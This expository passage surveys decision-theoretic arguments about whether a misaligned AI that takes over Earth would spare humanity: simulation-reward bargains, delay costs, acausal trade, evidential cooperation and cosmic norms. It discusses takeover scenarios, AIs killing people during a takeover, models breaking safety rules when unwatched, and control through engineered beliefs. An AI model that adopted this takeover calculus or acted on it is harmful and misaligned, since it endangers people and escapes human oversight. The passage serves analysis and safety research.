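By sparing humanity, the AI may give up much more than one planet. The fastest way to start spreading through space could be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for probes, which would make it uninhabitable. Sparing people would then delay the AI's spread, and galaxies move out of reach during any delay because space is expanding. Ord (2021) explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* that the region anything leaving Earth now could ever reach has a radius of 16.5 billion light years. This radius shrinks by about one light year each year, and about three galaxies a year pass out of reach forever.

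Volume varies with the cube of the radius, so the yearly loss is 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, put it at "about one part in five billion" and thought this too slow to justify rushing into space. But if 10²⁴ star systems are within reach, as Soares estimated, a one-year delay would lose the AI about 2 × 10¹⁴ of them, far more than an offer of ten planets would make up for.

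Aliens expanding toward us could increase the AI's loss from delay by taking territory it would otherwise have reached first. Matolcsi argued that if such civilizations were typically less than 100 million light years apart, one would already have taken Earth. He concluded that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of its territory. This figure is rough, since a sphere with a radius of 100 million light years loses about three parts in 100 million of its volume when its radius shrinks by one light year.

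The table shows the smallest payment an AI with linear returns would accept for a year's delay, as a share of everything the survivors own in each world they win.

| Weight of human success relative to this AI's success (*f*/*u*) | Delay costs 1 part in 5 billion | Delay costs 1 part in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| 1/10 | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 10 million |
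| 1/1,000 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1/1,000,000,000 | 20% | more than everything |

Matolcsi thought people could easily raise one part in ten million, which Greenblatt also suggested as a reasonable total. If everyone alive today had an equal share, about 800 people together would own that much. That amount would be enough for the first row of the table and just enough for the second.

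The difference between the payments for bodies and for digital copies would also have to be much larger. An AI that scanned everyone and then dismantled Earth would lose eight of its ten planets under Matolcsi's schedule but could save a year, which would be worth trillions of star systems. Habryka expected an AI to do something like this, perhaps reviving people a few years later. He also thought living people would be a danger to it, because they might use the extra time to build a rival. Matolcsi doubted that the delay would matter so much. He argued that a sensible AI would want to solve its own alignment problem before launching probes that it might lose control of, and that it could build its factories on Mars while it worked on that problem.

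### What else could go wrong

Matolcsi considered it very unlikely that a young AI could detect a simulation run by a civilization spanning many galaxies. The simulators could alter its perceptions and even its thoughts, and it would not know what physics or computing power existed outside. In the worst case, they could let life evolve on real planets under an artificial sky and watch it with tiny robots.

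One commenter, dxu, replied that an ideal reasoner would still favour base reality, because a program that produces the AI's observations through a simulation has to describe the physical world and also locate the simulation inside it, which makes the program longer. Matolcsi answered that the program for base reality has to locate Earth, and that pointing to a server on some other planet should take no more information. Nelson's model of AIXI had depended on the same difference in length, but neither he nor Matolcsi nor Matolcsi's critics calculated it.

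The AI might also conclude that the people it had defeated never had a chance, so that no successful humans existed to simulate it. Matolcsi suggested simulating civilizations less competent than ours, or tampering with the simulated AI's reasoning so that it wrongly reached this conclusion. A real AI that reached the same conclusion then couldn't trust its own calculation, though Matolcsi was unsure whether such tampering would be ethical. The rule about timing also helps, because an AI that has to commit before studying how competent people were must base its decision on something like an initial estimate of 20%, not on the 2⁻⁷⁵ it might find later. However, the AI could still look first, and only the possibility that someone is watching discourages it from doing so.

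Simulators with other aims could confuse the AI or offer it more than people would. A paperclip maximizer could reward young AIs that make paperclips, and one commenter noted that descendants of crows or crocodiles, with wishes of their own, might have built friendly AIs in other histories. Matolcsi expected few of these simulators to offer as much for Earth as people would. Many people would give up a galaxy in a world where they won to save Earth in a world where they lost, but most other simulators have nothing here they want to protect. He doubted that the crows' descendants would care much, because no crow ever feared that primates would kill its family and wished for a bargain to prevent it.

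Some AIs would want things that people could not ethically provide. If an AI loved fox-hunting, Matolcsi would offer it 30 planets of robot foxes instead of 10 planets of real ones, even if the AI found the robots less authentic. An AI that planned to treat the people in its own world cruelly might accept no substitute and so have no reason to cooperate.

Matolcsi also considered that the AI might not take the idea seriously, and might refuse to give up a tangible planet for simulators it had never seen. He guessed that an AI with this attitude wouldn't be capable of a complicated takeover, but he admitted that some very shrewd politicians would never accept an argument about simulations. When a reader predicted that the AI would ignore the simulation argument and turn people into paperclips, Matolcsi called this one of the most serious objections.

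Even an AI that accepted the deal could kill many people while taking over. If it thought it was equally likely to be in reality or in a simulation, any attack that raised its chance of winning a universe of 10²⁴ star systems by more than one part in 10²³ would be worth more to it than all ten planets. Increasing the reward to a ten-millionth of the universe raises that threshold only to one part in ten million. Matolcsi thought that the AI would have no reason to bomb Papua New Guinea, but that his plan wouldn't stop it from bombing the United States if that helped it win. He still considered the plan a strong argument against the view that a takeover has more than an 80% chance of killing literally everyone.

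The simulations would also create minds that could suffer. Matolcsi's rule is that everyone the simulators create should end up glad to exist. He would prefer the simulated people to be actors from outside the simulation or to lack consciousness, and otherwise he would give them a good afterlife. The AI itself can't be an actor, and it can't always lack consciousness, because a conscious AI would then know it was real. Matolcsi would also never allow anyone to simulate an AI so miserable that nothing could make it glad to exist, so if one arose in reality, it could infer that it was real and kill everyone. He accepted this gap in the plan rather than give up the rule.

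### Binding the people of the far future

Matolcsi wanted to commit in advance to giving the reward. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood Research, said that nobody should make this commitment, because acausal trade could turn out to be "really scary". He said people should commit only to thinking carefully about the plan later and carrying it out if it still seems good. Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, thought the commitment was impossible, because nothing people do today would bind them after that transformation.

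These objections are in some tension, since a promise can hardly trap people if it doesn't bind them. But if either is right, the AI can't be sure that anyone will reward it, and Dai thought this made the argument much weaker. He described Matolcsi's commitment as one agent yelling at another to do something it doesn't want to do. Matolcsi's future self would keep the promise only if he already thought it right, which would make the yelling unnecessary. Dai allowed that people might keep such promises out of moral uncertainty, in case they owed something to their former selves, but he doubted that people in the far future would think this way.

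Another commenter, Anthony DiGiovanni, agreed but was surprised to hear this from Dai, since an updateless agent would honour such a policy. Dai replied that he no longer fully endorsed updateless decision theory, though he knew of no better one. If his future self followed it, he said, that would be because he then believed it was correct, not because he had committed to it in 2024. He added that the theory could become binding if people built it into AIs that would then never abandon it, which he opposed even more strongly.

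Greenblatt thought a commitment would rarely be needed. Someone who cares as much about other worlds as about their own can decide to reward the AI when the time comes. A causal decision theorist has no reason to commit in order to influence distant strangers, and an updateless agent behaves as if already committed. Only people who favour their own world and follow evidential decision theory would have a use for a commitment. Greenblatt did think a binding promise could be useful during the takeover itself, when sparing people requires the AI to give up the most and it may not yet be able to predict what the survivors would do. A commitment would therefore be most useful when the AI would have to take it on trust.

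Matolcsi's promise binds nobody, but he wrote his post mainly so that a future AI would take it as evidence that civilizations like ours, when unsure about alignment, tend to produce people who want to pay. Suppose the AI initially thinks that 10% of surviving civilizations would pay. If posts like Matolcsi's appear in 80% of the civilizations that would pay and 40% of those that wouldn't, reading one raises its estimate to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.36), or about 18%. If *f* equals *u* and the survivors offer ten times what the AI gives up, it needs an estimate above 10%, so the post could change its decision. If such posts are equally common in both kinds of civilization, reading one doesn't change the AI's estimate. Dai's objection gives some reason to expect this, because if people's values change completely, their earlier writing is a poor guide to what they will do.

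Matolcsi eventually agreed with Shlegeris that nobody should promise a specific action until people understand the dangers of acausal trade. He replaced his commitment with a weaker one, saying that if humanity wins and he is alive to see it, he will remember how frightening it was not to know. He said he would then argue for the plan, and spend a significant part of his own resources on it if necessary, unless someone had found a serious objection unknown today. He invited others to make the same commitment.

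Unlike Shlegeris's version, this promise doesn't let Matolcsi back out just because the planets have other uses, since he already knows they will. It still depends on his remaining someone who keeps his word, but not on strangers with unfamiliar values. If people now alive live through the change, some of the survivors will be the same people who once feared for their families.

### Anthropic capture

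Bostrom had described a more general form of the idea ten years earlier, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and called it "anthropic capture". The EA Forum's article defines it as a method of capability control in which an AI thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward. Capability control limits what an AI can do, and Bostrom distinguished it from motivation selection, which tries to give an AI goals that are good for people. According to the philosopher John Danaher's account for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Bostrom held that people must apply either kind of method before the AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be too powerful to control.

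Anthropic capture is an odd kind of capability control, since the AI keeps all its abilities and holds back only because of what it believes. Its definition also doesn't specify who the simulators are or what they want. Matolcsi's plan specifies both and adds a reward for the AI. Greenblatt thought that an AI with linear returns and a sound decision theory would care about the reward and hardly at all about anthropic capture, so anthropic capture would matter mainly for less ideal reasoners.

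A more recent proposal, Habdank's *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026), focuses on the belief itself. It starts from evidence that advanced models follow safety rules under supervision and break them when they think nobody is watching. Habdank draws on forensic psychology, where some belief systems reduce antisocial behaviour among psychopaths by convincing them that someone is always watching and that consequences are inevitable, and adapts this into an engineered worldview for AIs called Simulation Theology. If the belief alone is enough to restrain an AI, nobody in the far future has to keep a promise or give up a planet. But an AI that could work out what its supposed observers would do might stop believing in them, whereas Matolcsi's plan could still work on such an AI if enough people really intended to give the reward.

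## Cooperation through correlated decisions

Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) proposed a form of cooperation now called evidential cooperation in large worlds. Oesterheld argued that a large enough universe probably contains many agents who think about decisions much as we do but want different things. If we choose to help them get what they want, that is evidence that some of them are choosing to help us. We don't have to simulate the agents we want to influence, as Matolcsi's survivors do, or read their code, as FairBot does.

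### Hofstadter's letter

The proposal builds on an idea that Douglas Hofstadter named "superrationality" in 1983. In Oesterheld's simplified version of Hofstadter's experiment, 20 people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without consulting one another. Anyone who answers C adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, and anyone who answers D adds $5 to their own. D pays better whatever the others do, but each person gets $38 if everyone answers C and only $5 if everyone answers D.

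The letter also states that all the recipients are highly rational. Hofstadter argued that if the letter has one rational answer, each recipient can expect the others to reach the same answer she does. He compared them to schoolchildren, who work out what 507 divided by 13 is rather than choosing it. A recipient therefore needs to compare only the outcomes in which everyone answers alike, and she should answer C.

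Real people are less alike than this, but the argument can still hold if they differ somewhat. Suppose that if one recipient answers C, the probability that each of the other 19 answers C is higher by δ. She gives up $5 and expects 19 × $2 × δ more from the others, so C is better if δ is above 5/38, or about 13%.

Her answer doesn't cause any of this increase, so causal decision theory recommends D. Evidential decision theory counts the whole of δ, and logical decision theory counts it to the extent that the recipients are running the same reasoning. Nor does a causal theorist have any reason to commit herself to C in advance if the others are in distant parts of the universe, where her commitment can't affect them. (Quantum branches that have yet to split from ours are a partial exception.)

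Her knowledge of the others also matters. In another of Oesterheld's cases, a postal worker who predicts the replies almost perfectly tells her that 18 of the other 19 will answer D. Her own answer is then almost no evidence about theirs, and δ falls to nearly zero. If she were updateless, she would still answer C, because before hearing the prediction she would have wanted everyone to ignore it. People on Earth usually know a good deal about one another, which is one reason Oesterheld applies superrationality to agents too far away to observe.

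### Helping strangers

Oesterheld imagines an agent who wants only to reduce suffering and lives where little remains. She can add 1 unit to her own goal, or she can create a happy society that makes art and does science, which adds 100 units to the goals of agents elsewhere. Far away, a second agent, who cares about art, lives in a world that is already full of interesting things but also full of suffering. The second agent could relieve that suffering at little loss to her own goal. If the two agents reason alike, one's decision to help is evidence that the other helps too.

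Our correlation with any one agent may be tiny. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us at all. If a billion others do, and our helping makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to help, we can expect 10 million more helpers. He denies that this is a gamble on a remote possibility. If each of a million balls in a box has a one in a thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue ones. However, this reasoning requires the chances to be mostly independent. If there is a 1% chance that we correlate with everybody and a 99% chance that we correlate with nobody, helping is a gamble however many agents there are.

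The agents we help don't have to be the ones who help us. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi and Aldred, 2024) describes three agents who reason alike. A can keep $1 or give B $4, B can keep $1 or give C $5, and C can keep $2 or give A $7. If all three give, they end up with $7, $4 and $5, instead of $1, $1 and $2. This is a new answer to what a victorious AI would gain by sparing people who have nothing to offer. Oesterheld thinks an agent should help fellow cooperators who can't help it, because its decision may correlate with those of others who can help it.

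### When helping pays

Suppose there are two groups of *N* agents, one that wants flourishing lives and one that wants paperclips, wherever in the universe they are. An agent that helps the other group loses *c* units of what its own group wants and produces *b* units of what the other group wants. Its decision to help raises the probability that each member of the other group helps by *r*, and that each other member of its own group helps by *s*. The second correlation counts against helping, because a paperclip maximizer loses paperclips whenever another paperclip maximizer helps people. Helping pays if

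*b* × *r* × *N* > *c* × (1 + *s* × (*N* − 1)).

Let *c* be 1 and *b* be 5. With one agent in each group, *r* has to be above 0.2. With a million in each group and *s* at 0.002, the agent expects to lose about 2,001 units by helping, so *r* only has to be above about 0.0004. If *r* is 0.001, the agent should help, because it expects to gain 5,000 units before subtracting that loss.

In large groups, the condition for helping is approximately *r*/*s* > *c*/*b*. Halving both correlations leaves *r*/*s* unchanged, so weak correlation in general is not an objection to helping. Helping becomes a mistake when an agent correlates much more strongly with those who share its goals than with those who don't.

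Chi and Aldred reach a similar result with unequal groups. In their example, 10,000 out of a million agents share our values. Each agent can produce either $1 worth of what it values or $3 worth spread evenly over what everyone values. With the same correlations of 0.002 and 0.001, the first policy yields about $21 worth of what we value, and the second about $30. The two policies yield the same amount when *r* is about 0.0007, roughly a third of *s*.

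### Treutlein's model

These examples assume that everyone knows what helping consists of and how much of it to do. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, uses bargaining theory to address both questions. Each player in his model has a type, made up of its values and its circumstances. A player of type *t* gives probability *p*(*t*′ | *t*) to any other player's being of type *t*′. If there are many players and the value they produce in different universes simply adds up, a joint policy benefits type *t* when

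Σ *p*(*t*′ | *t*) × *G*(*t*′) > *p*(*t* | *t*) × *L*,

where the sum covers all the other types, *G*(*t*′) is what *t* gains when a player of type *t*′ follows the policy, and *L* is what it loses when a player of its own type does. Doubt about whether strangers reason similarly enough lowers the weight of their type. If it lowers every type's weight equally, including *t*'s own, the decision stays the same.

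The gains can shrink quickly if players expect most others to share their values. The table applies Treutlein's formulas to two equally common types with equal resources and shows how much each gains over working only for itself. In the last column, each player has a billion units of resources.

| Probability that another player has the other type's values | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
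|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

Treutlein favours dividing the gains by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the players' gains over what they would get without a deal. In his example, a rich player has 10 units of resources and a poor player in another universe has 5. The rich player values every unit spent on its goal equally, at 1. The poor player has diminishing returns within each universe, where *x* units spent on its goal are worth √(2*x*) to it. If each spends only on its own goal, the rich player gets 10 and the poor player about 3.16. Under the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 units on the poor player's goal and the rest on the rich player's, so the rich player gets about 11.3 and the poor player about 3.85.

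Both would still gain if each spent any other amount between 1.25 and 2.5 units on the poor player's goal. Treutlein prefers the Nash solution because it follows from a few plausible axioms, which similar reasoners might find independently. Oesterheld had suggested putting everyone's utilities on a common scale and maximizing the sum, but Treutlein shows that one such method can leave a player worse off than with no deal. The rich and poor players in the example would lose little by disagreeing about terms. If each acts on the deal that suits it best, with the rich player spending 1.25 units on the poor player's goal and the poor player spending 2.5, they still get 11.25 and 3.82. Treutlein leaves open how much players would lose through such disagreements in general.

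Deals can also harm outsiders. In a three-player example, two players can each raise their payoff from 5 to 8 by cooperating with each other, but this reduces the third player's payoff from 15 to 5. No agreement among all three gives the first two at least 8 each and the third at least 15. People could be in the third player's position if AIs elsewhere gained more by cooperating without them.

The model represents correlation using dependency equilibria, a concept introduced by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In such an equilibrium, the players share a belief about how their actions are correlated, and each action they take has the best expected result given that they take it. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be a dependency equilibrium. If the players' actions are independent, the only equilibria are those in which each player pursues only its own goals.

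Treutlein proved that any outcome at least as good for every type as working alone is a dependency equilibrium. This leaves far too many equilibria to predict what anyone will do, as with Tennenholtz's programs. The model can show that a belief in correlation is consistent with rational choice, but not that it is true. Treutlein describes the inference from "I choose the Nash solution" to "others do too" as a judgement of psychological plausibility.

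He also sees no principled way to distinguish this kind of cooperation from acausal trade through mutual simulation. To predict what a stranger would do if I helped, I have to model someone who is predicting the same thing about me, so neither of us can settle our beliefs before choosing. Max Daniel commented on a draft that this was connected to some of his reasons for doubting that the idea has practical implications for humans.

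### Would a misaligned AI correlate with us?

Chi and Aldred apply the argument to misaligned AIs as well as aliens. They propose that an agent should help other cooperators' values whenever it can serve them more efficiently than its own. Under this policy, a paperclip maximizer might spare Earth and a friendly AI might make some paperclips, as in the trade between branches. Chi and Aldred conclude that it may be important to make AIs cooperative toward other values, whether or not the AIs are aligned.

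In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Lukas Finnveden also suggests trying to make misaligned AIs sympathetic to the idea. He tentatively estimates that cooperation with distant evolved aliens makes work that benefits other civilizations 1.5 to 10 times as important. He considers cooperation with distant misaligned AIs separately.

The AI would be acting for the benefit of cooperators elsewhere, and they would have to care what happens on Earth. Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* therefore focuses on agents' "universe-wide values". A commenter on the LessWrong version of the explainer *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs* suspected that many people reject the argument because they don't care much about distant events. The reply conceded that this would limit the argument's practical relevance.

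Chi and Aldred argue that an AI's decision could correlate with ours because successful agents tend to reason in similarly effective ways. Some of these agents will conclude that they should cooperate with their copies, and some of those will extend the conclusion to strangers. But they expect the correlation to weaken as agents become less alike, from a near-copy wearing different shoes to a randomly chosen alien or AI. They also note that misaligned superintelligences may be the agents most able to help us and among the hardest to influence. Our near-copies in other branches correlate with us strongly, but they have less power and already want much the same things as we do.

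The postal worker's information creates a further difficulty. An AI that has conquered Earth already knows what the people there did, so its decision to spare them gives it no new evidence about them. That decision could still be evidence about agents the AI hasn't observed, such as a friendly AI in another branch. Two superintelligences might well reason more like each other than like humans. In that case, people's willingness to cooperate would matter mainly because it affects what kind of AI they build.

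### Estimating the correlation

Oesterheld admits that it is difficult to find general principles for how different agents' decisions correlate. He compares the problem to applying Kant's categorical imperative, which requires a person to work out what general rule she is acting on. He thinks people have good intuitions about correlation. For example, if we see Anna, wounded in the right arm, apply a bandage with her left, we expect Bob, wounded in the left arm, to use his right. But this expectation relies on our experience of people dealing with injuries, and we have no experience of alien civilizations deciding whether to help strangers.

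Perhaps some agents do the opposite of what we do. Oesterheld thinks evolution would rarely produce such agents, and he points out that the decisions of a large group can be only so negatively correlated. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree. For *n* agents who each either help or don't, the average covariance between pairs can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(*n* − 1)), which is almost zero for a million agents. This is a reason to expect that negative correlations don't dominate overall, but the sizes of *r* and *s* are still unknown.

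Chi and Aldred reply that only the ratio between the two matters in a large population. They call the size of this ratio "highly contested" and take no joint position, though Chi thinks it is high enough. At the time, they knew of no public critique of evidential cooperation. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, has since argued that agents should plausibly expect to correlate much more with those who share their values. He doubts that evidential cooperation can guide humans or early AIs, and thinks it probably can't guide superintelligences either. In the two-group example, if *r* were a tenth of *s*, an agent would lose about 2,001 units by helping and gain only 1,000.

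Oesterheld had already considered the objection that we correlate only with near-copies, who mostly share our values. He answered that agents with any goals can use the same decision theory. This is a good reason to think *r* is above zero, but a shared decision theory doesn't guarantee that two agents estimate their correlations the same way. He also holds that acting for a particular reason is no evidence about agents who don't care about that reason. For example, someone who spares an insect out of kindness learns nothing about paperclip maximizers. If she spares it because of the argument for superrationality, her choice is evidence only about agents who accept that argument.

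It is also unclear which agents face "the same" decision. Oesterheld imagines Dennis, who hopes that everyone will follow the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The rule fails because Dana, reasoning in the same way, will make an exception for herself. This rules out descriptions of the decision that blatantly favour one agent, but many reasonable ones remain. An AI could see its choice as whether to spare a planet, honour a bargain or help strangers, and each description suggests a different set of counterparts. Chi and Aldred recommend the most abstract description, which is whether to commit to cooperating with others who reason this way. Defenders expect many agents to find this description natural, and think that uncertainty about it reduces the gains without eliminating them. But Treutlein lists the right reference class as an open question.

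Even a willing cooperator has to know what others want. Chi and Aldred think we can already make broad guesses, such as that agents who reason this way usually prefer more resources to fewer. They expect these guesses to improve once people have smarter AIs or have met aliens. But misaligned AIs probably have more varied values than evolution produces, which makes their wants harder to guess. If an agent predictably fails to benefit others, they have no reason to cooperate with it.

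Treutlein raises the possibility that there are about as many sets of values as agents. If so, few agents would share any one set, however large the universe is. The two-group example would then become the version with one agent on each side, where *r* has to be above 0.2. That is well above the 0.01 Oesterheld used to illustrate how weak correlations add up.

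## A bargain or norm among all powerful agents

In every trade described so far, an AI has to guess who its partners are and what they want. According to the most ambitious argument, it could skip much of this guessing because superintelligences everywhere would settle on one bargain or code of conduct. An AI that had taken over Earth could then work out the terms by reasoning, and humans would be safe if those terms protected weaker beings.

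### Scott Alexander's pact

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave the simplest version in an essay of 1 April 2018. He joked that laypeople should speculate about God only on April Fools' Day or during Passover, which overlapped that year. His argument has six steps.

1. Every logically coherent mathematical structure exists as a universe, and simpler ones exist "more", or have more weight. Alexander took this idea from the physicist Max Tegmark.
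2. In each universe, life arises and eventually builds a superintelligence that takes complete control.
3. These superintelligences can't affect one another, but they can model the simplest universes and find out who rules them, so they can trade. One that wants paperclips might spare a small civilization if one that wants to protect sentient beings makes paperclips out of an uninhabited star.
4. It is more efficient to merge goals than to arrange each trade separately. In a "values handshake", two AIs with a 60% and a 40% chance of winning a war would both rewrite themselves to pursue a 60-40 mix of their goals. All the superintelligences could do the same in one large pact.
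5. Strong members might give weak ones equal weight, for the reason that an updateless agent pays in counterfactual mugging: they could have been the weak ones.
6. The pact then maximizes the total utility of everyone willing to join, which is what utilitarians think morality requires.

Alexander gave three reasons why the merged entity would care about mortals in universes it doesn't yet control. First, altruistic species built some of its members. Second, the mortals may one day build another member, which could ask for kindness to its makers as part of the deal. Third, mortals who act as the entity wishes could earn provisional membership, and the entity would reward them by continuing their lives in a simulation after they die. An unfriendly AI that joined the pact would have to give weight to people's welfare as well as to its own goal, such as making paperclips.

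He thought every sane superintelligence would join because joining is always better for it than staying out. Whether joining is always better depends on how the pact combines its members' goals. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips controls 90 stars in one universe, and an AI that wants thumbtacks controls 10 in another. In each universe, half the stars can each yield 2 units of paperclips or 1 of thumbtacks, and the other half can each yield 1 of paperclips or 2 of thumbtacks.

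| Arrangement | Paperclips (strong AI) | Thumbtacks (weak AI) |
|---|---|---|
| No pact | 135 | 15 |
| Maximize the sum, with equal weights | 100 | 100 |
| Maximize the sum, weighted 90 to 10 by power | 150 | 0 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 138.75 | 22.5 |

The strong AI loses 35 units by joining a pact with equal weights. If weights are proportional to power, the weak AI loses everything, because the weighted sum is highest when every star is used to make paperclips. Both gain under the Nash solution, but the weak AI gets much less than it would with equal weights. The strong AI could favour equal weights if it judged the pact as though it didn't know its own strength. Without the pact, it would then have an even chance of 135 or 15 units, an average of 75, whereas the pact offers 100 either way.

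### Armstrong's obstacles

Stuart Armstrong had examined agreements of this kind the year before, in a series of eight posts on acausal trade. He called them pre-existence deals, because an agent would have to honour terms that it might have accepted before it knew which agent it would be. He imagined someone telling you that you had an even chance of being born with radically different and stupid values, and asking you to do something for those values now. An agent that expects a counterfactual mugging can profit by committing to pay before the coin toss, but no agent can commit to anything before it exists, so it is always too late to gain from a pre-existence deal. By the same reasoning, an AI that has always known it was the strong one gains nothing by acting as if it might have been weak.

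Armstrong allowed an exception for cases where the worlds in which things went differently really exist and the agent cares about them. The agent then has someone to trade with, and the deal is ordinary acausal trade. Suppose there is a second pair of universes with the strengths reversed, so that the thumbtack AI has 90 stars and the paperclip AI has 10. If both pairs have the same weight, the goal of making paperclips gets 135 + 15 = 150 units without the pact and 200 with it. Alexander's fifth step therefore depends heavily on his first, that everything coherent exists. The second pair must also have enough weight, because if it has less than about 41% of the first pair's, the strong paperclip AI still does better by refusing equal terms.

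The agents would thus have to agree on how much weight to give each universe, and Armstrong asked how they could come to share a prior, meaning the same initial probabilities. Weighting universes by simplicity doesn't settle this, because the length of a description depends on the language used, as it did in Nelson's model of AIXI. Armstrong also asked how much effort agents would have to put into ruling out logically impossible partners.

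He had expected the rest of the subject to raise subtle theoretical questions, but concluded that most of the obstacles are practical. Traders must divide the gains and avoid extortion. Their goals may be incompatible, or their decision procedures or ideas of fairness may differ. Someone may have deliberately designed an agent not to trade acausally. Unusual agents face a further problem because traders in other universes can't learn that a particular agent exists. They can only estimate which kinds of agent are likely, and they will produce little for a kind they think rare.

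These obstacles reinforce one another through what Armstrong called the "double decrease". When a network loses members, the remaining ones gain less from it and so contribute less. If each member's contribution is proportional to the number of members, 100 members might give 1 unit each, or 100 in total, while 50 would give half a unit each, or 25 in total. Armstrong still thought a lot of trade might happen, because the number of potential agents could be absurdly high. But he warned that these partners exist only in our heads, where our biases can affect our estimates of them.

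Armstrong knew of only one major detailed example, an earlier one by Alexander. In it, an AI realises that it probably isn't the first, and tries to surrender to an older AI by simulating how that AI would react. Armstrong pointed out that this isn't acausal trade, since the younger AI is preparing for a meeting that may take place.

Even people who took acausal trade seriously had trouble saying what the trades would be. In one forum exchange, a writer said they had heard that AI safety should consider acausal trades across Tegmark's multiverse. A reader who thought such trades were valid, but had never heard that they mattered for AI safety, asked which trades the writer meant. The writer supposed that a friendly AI should cooperate with others to spread happiness and reduce suffering across the multiverse, but couldn't name a proponent and allowed that "perhaps this is hearsay". The reader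 didn't know of any really important way to trade across the multiverse either. Another participant wondered whether the writer had overheard them discussing trade between quantum branches, which they called a disappointing consolation prize. That participant added that they weren't really convinced by their own argument.

That exchange suggests that the claim had spread more widely than any detailed version of it, though it doesn't rule out such a trade.

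### Norms in place of deals

Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, tried to make the idea less strange by giving up the search for particular partners. He again favoured proofs over simulations. He thought agents could do better than trade one to one by asking what the whole "acausal economy" values and producing that, so that many civilizations reward them at once. They can also agree on norms, such as refusing certain kinds of trade. Critch thinks moral philosophers have long been doing something similar when they ask what beings who reflect on how to behave would agree on.

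His main candidate for a widely shared norm is respect for boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, fences, firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Under this norm, aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth, and a civilization in another universe should get it before filling our world with copies of itself. An AI that dismantled Earth for materials would violate the norm about as severely as possible.

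Critch nevertheless strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey such norms, just as people often don't, and he says the norms do not solve the danger of extinction. His claim is therefore much weaker than Alexander's claim that every sane superintelligence would join the bargain.

A reader asked why civilizations wouldn't just merge their goals. Critch replied that they would need norms before they could merge. They would have to decide whether to add their utilities or multiply them, as in Nash bargaining, and how to deal with a member that had exaggerated its preferences to get a larger share. In the example with the stars, the weak AI gets 100 units, 22.5 or nothing, depending on the method. The same reader thought that if AI is as dangerous elsewhere as it seems to be here, unaligned AIs could make up most of the acausal economy, and their norms would be harder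 to predict.

Other readers doubted that humans would benefit. The usual reason to be nice to others is that they will be nice in return, which matters less to an agent that nobody can threaten. One reader wrote that perhaps humans aren't advanced enough to count as "others", or perhaps our treatment of animals has already marked us as defectors. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *Acausal normalcy* thought that powerful beings have less to gain from cooperation, though they may be unsure how powerful they relatively are. The commenter concluded that the norms of powerful beings should count for more, almost in proportion to their power.

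### What would everyone say?

Critch (2026) gave a more exact definition in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, published on 28 February. It relies on Schelling points, which are answers that people can converge on without communicating. For example, two people who have to meet in Paris but can't arrange a time or place will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. Critch imagines asking a moral question, such as "Is stealing good or bad?", to a population covering every plausible kind of intelligent civilization. Each member answers separately, and it is common knowledge that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. The "cosmic Schelling norm" is the answer that most of them would give.

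Critch argues that the answer for stealing is "bad". He defines stealing as taking resources from within an agent's boundaries, without permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. Any civilization needs some of those expectations to be stable, so the case against stealing is short and general, while the case for it needs contrived assumptions. Diverse minds would notice this difference and expect one another to notice it, which gives them all more reason to answer "bad". He thinks similar reasoning shows that it is bad for one civilization to destroy another.

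He also gives an example in which this method fails. Suppose 10% of the population would call some act good for a simple reason, 20% would call it bad for another simple reason, and 70% would call it good for a reason too complicated for us to understand. We would see only the simple reasons and guess "bad", though 80% would call it good. If superintelligences have complicated reasons for their norms, humans may be unable to predict those norms well.

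A larger problem is that an agent can recognise a norm without following it. Critch says that a civilization could know the cosmic answer and do the opposite, and that a norm could have almost no followers. In the comments on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, he compared this to communities he knew growing up, where everyone would have given "bad" as the expected answer about premarital sex, though most people were having it. An AI could likewise know that the cosmic answer forbids destroying humanity, and destroy it anyway. Critch replies that following such norms makes an agent a more attractive partner. But this gives the AI a reason to follow them only if it expects to gain from partners.

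Some commenters also questioned whether everyone would ask the same question. One described a civilization that had conquered its planet and was made up of countless agents, all aligned to a central superintelligence, that shut one another down and took one another's resources whenever this was efficient. For such a civilization, stealing might be good or might never arise as a moral issue. Another commenter suggested splitting the question in two, so that stealing from one's own group is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. Critch answered that groups belong to larger groups, which do better if their members don't rob each other. But an AI that has conquered Earth and expects to meet no equals has little need for any larger group that includes the people there.

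### Karma tests

The 2025 post *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* tries to supply the missing motive. It addresses Soares's worry that a victorious AI may conclude that humans never had a chance. It proposes that simulators alter the minds of simulated beings so that the beings never think of certain parts of mathematics and logic, and instead believe false replacements that seem to make correct predictions. If a being notices an inconsistency, the simulators rewind its thoughts and edit them again. The simulators would mainly hide "Kingmaker Logic", the post's term for the facts that determine which kind of agent ends up ruling the universe.

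A simulated agent could believe that it had absolute power, and that no rival could have existed unless logic were different. In one example, the rulers are a cabal of old ladies who have mastered wizardry and believe that mathematics proves magic should exist. If they spare some resources for the weak, the simulators bring them into the real world and reward them generously. Otherwise they become ordinary citizens without a reward. An AI that heard of such tests could never be sure it wasn't in one, even if it had a strong proof that humans always lose.

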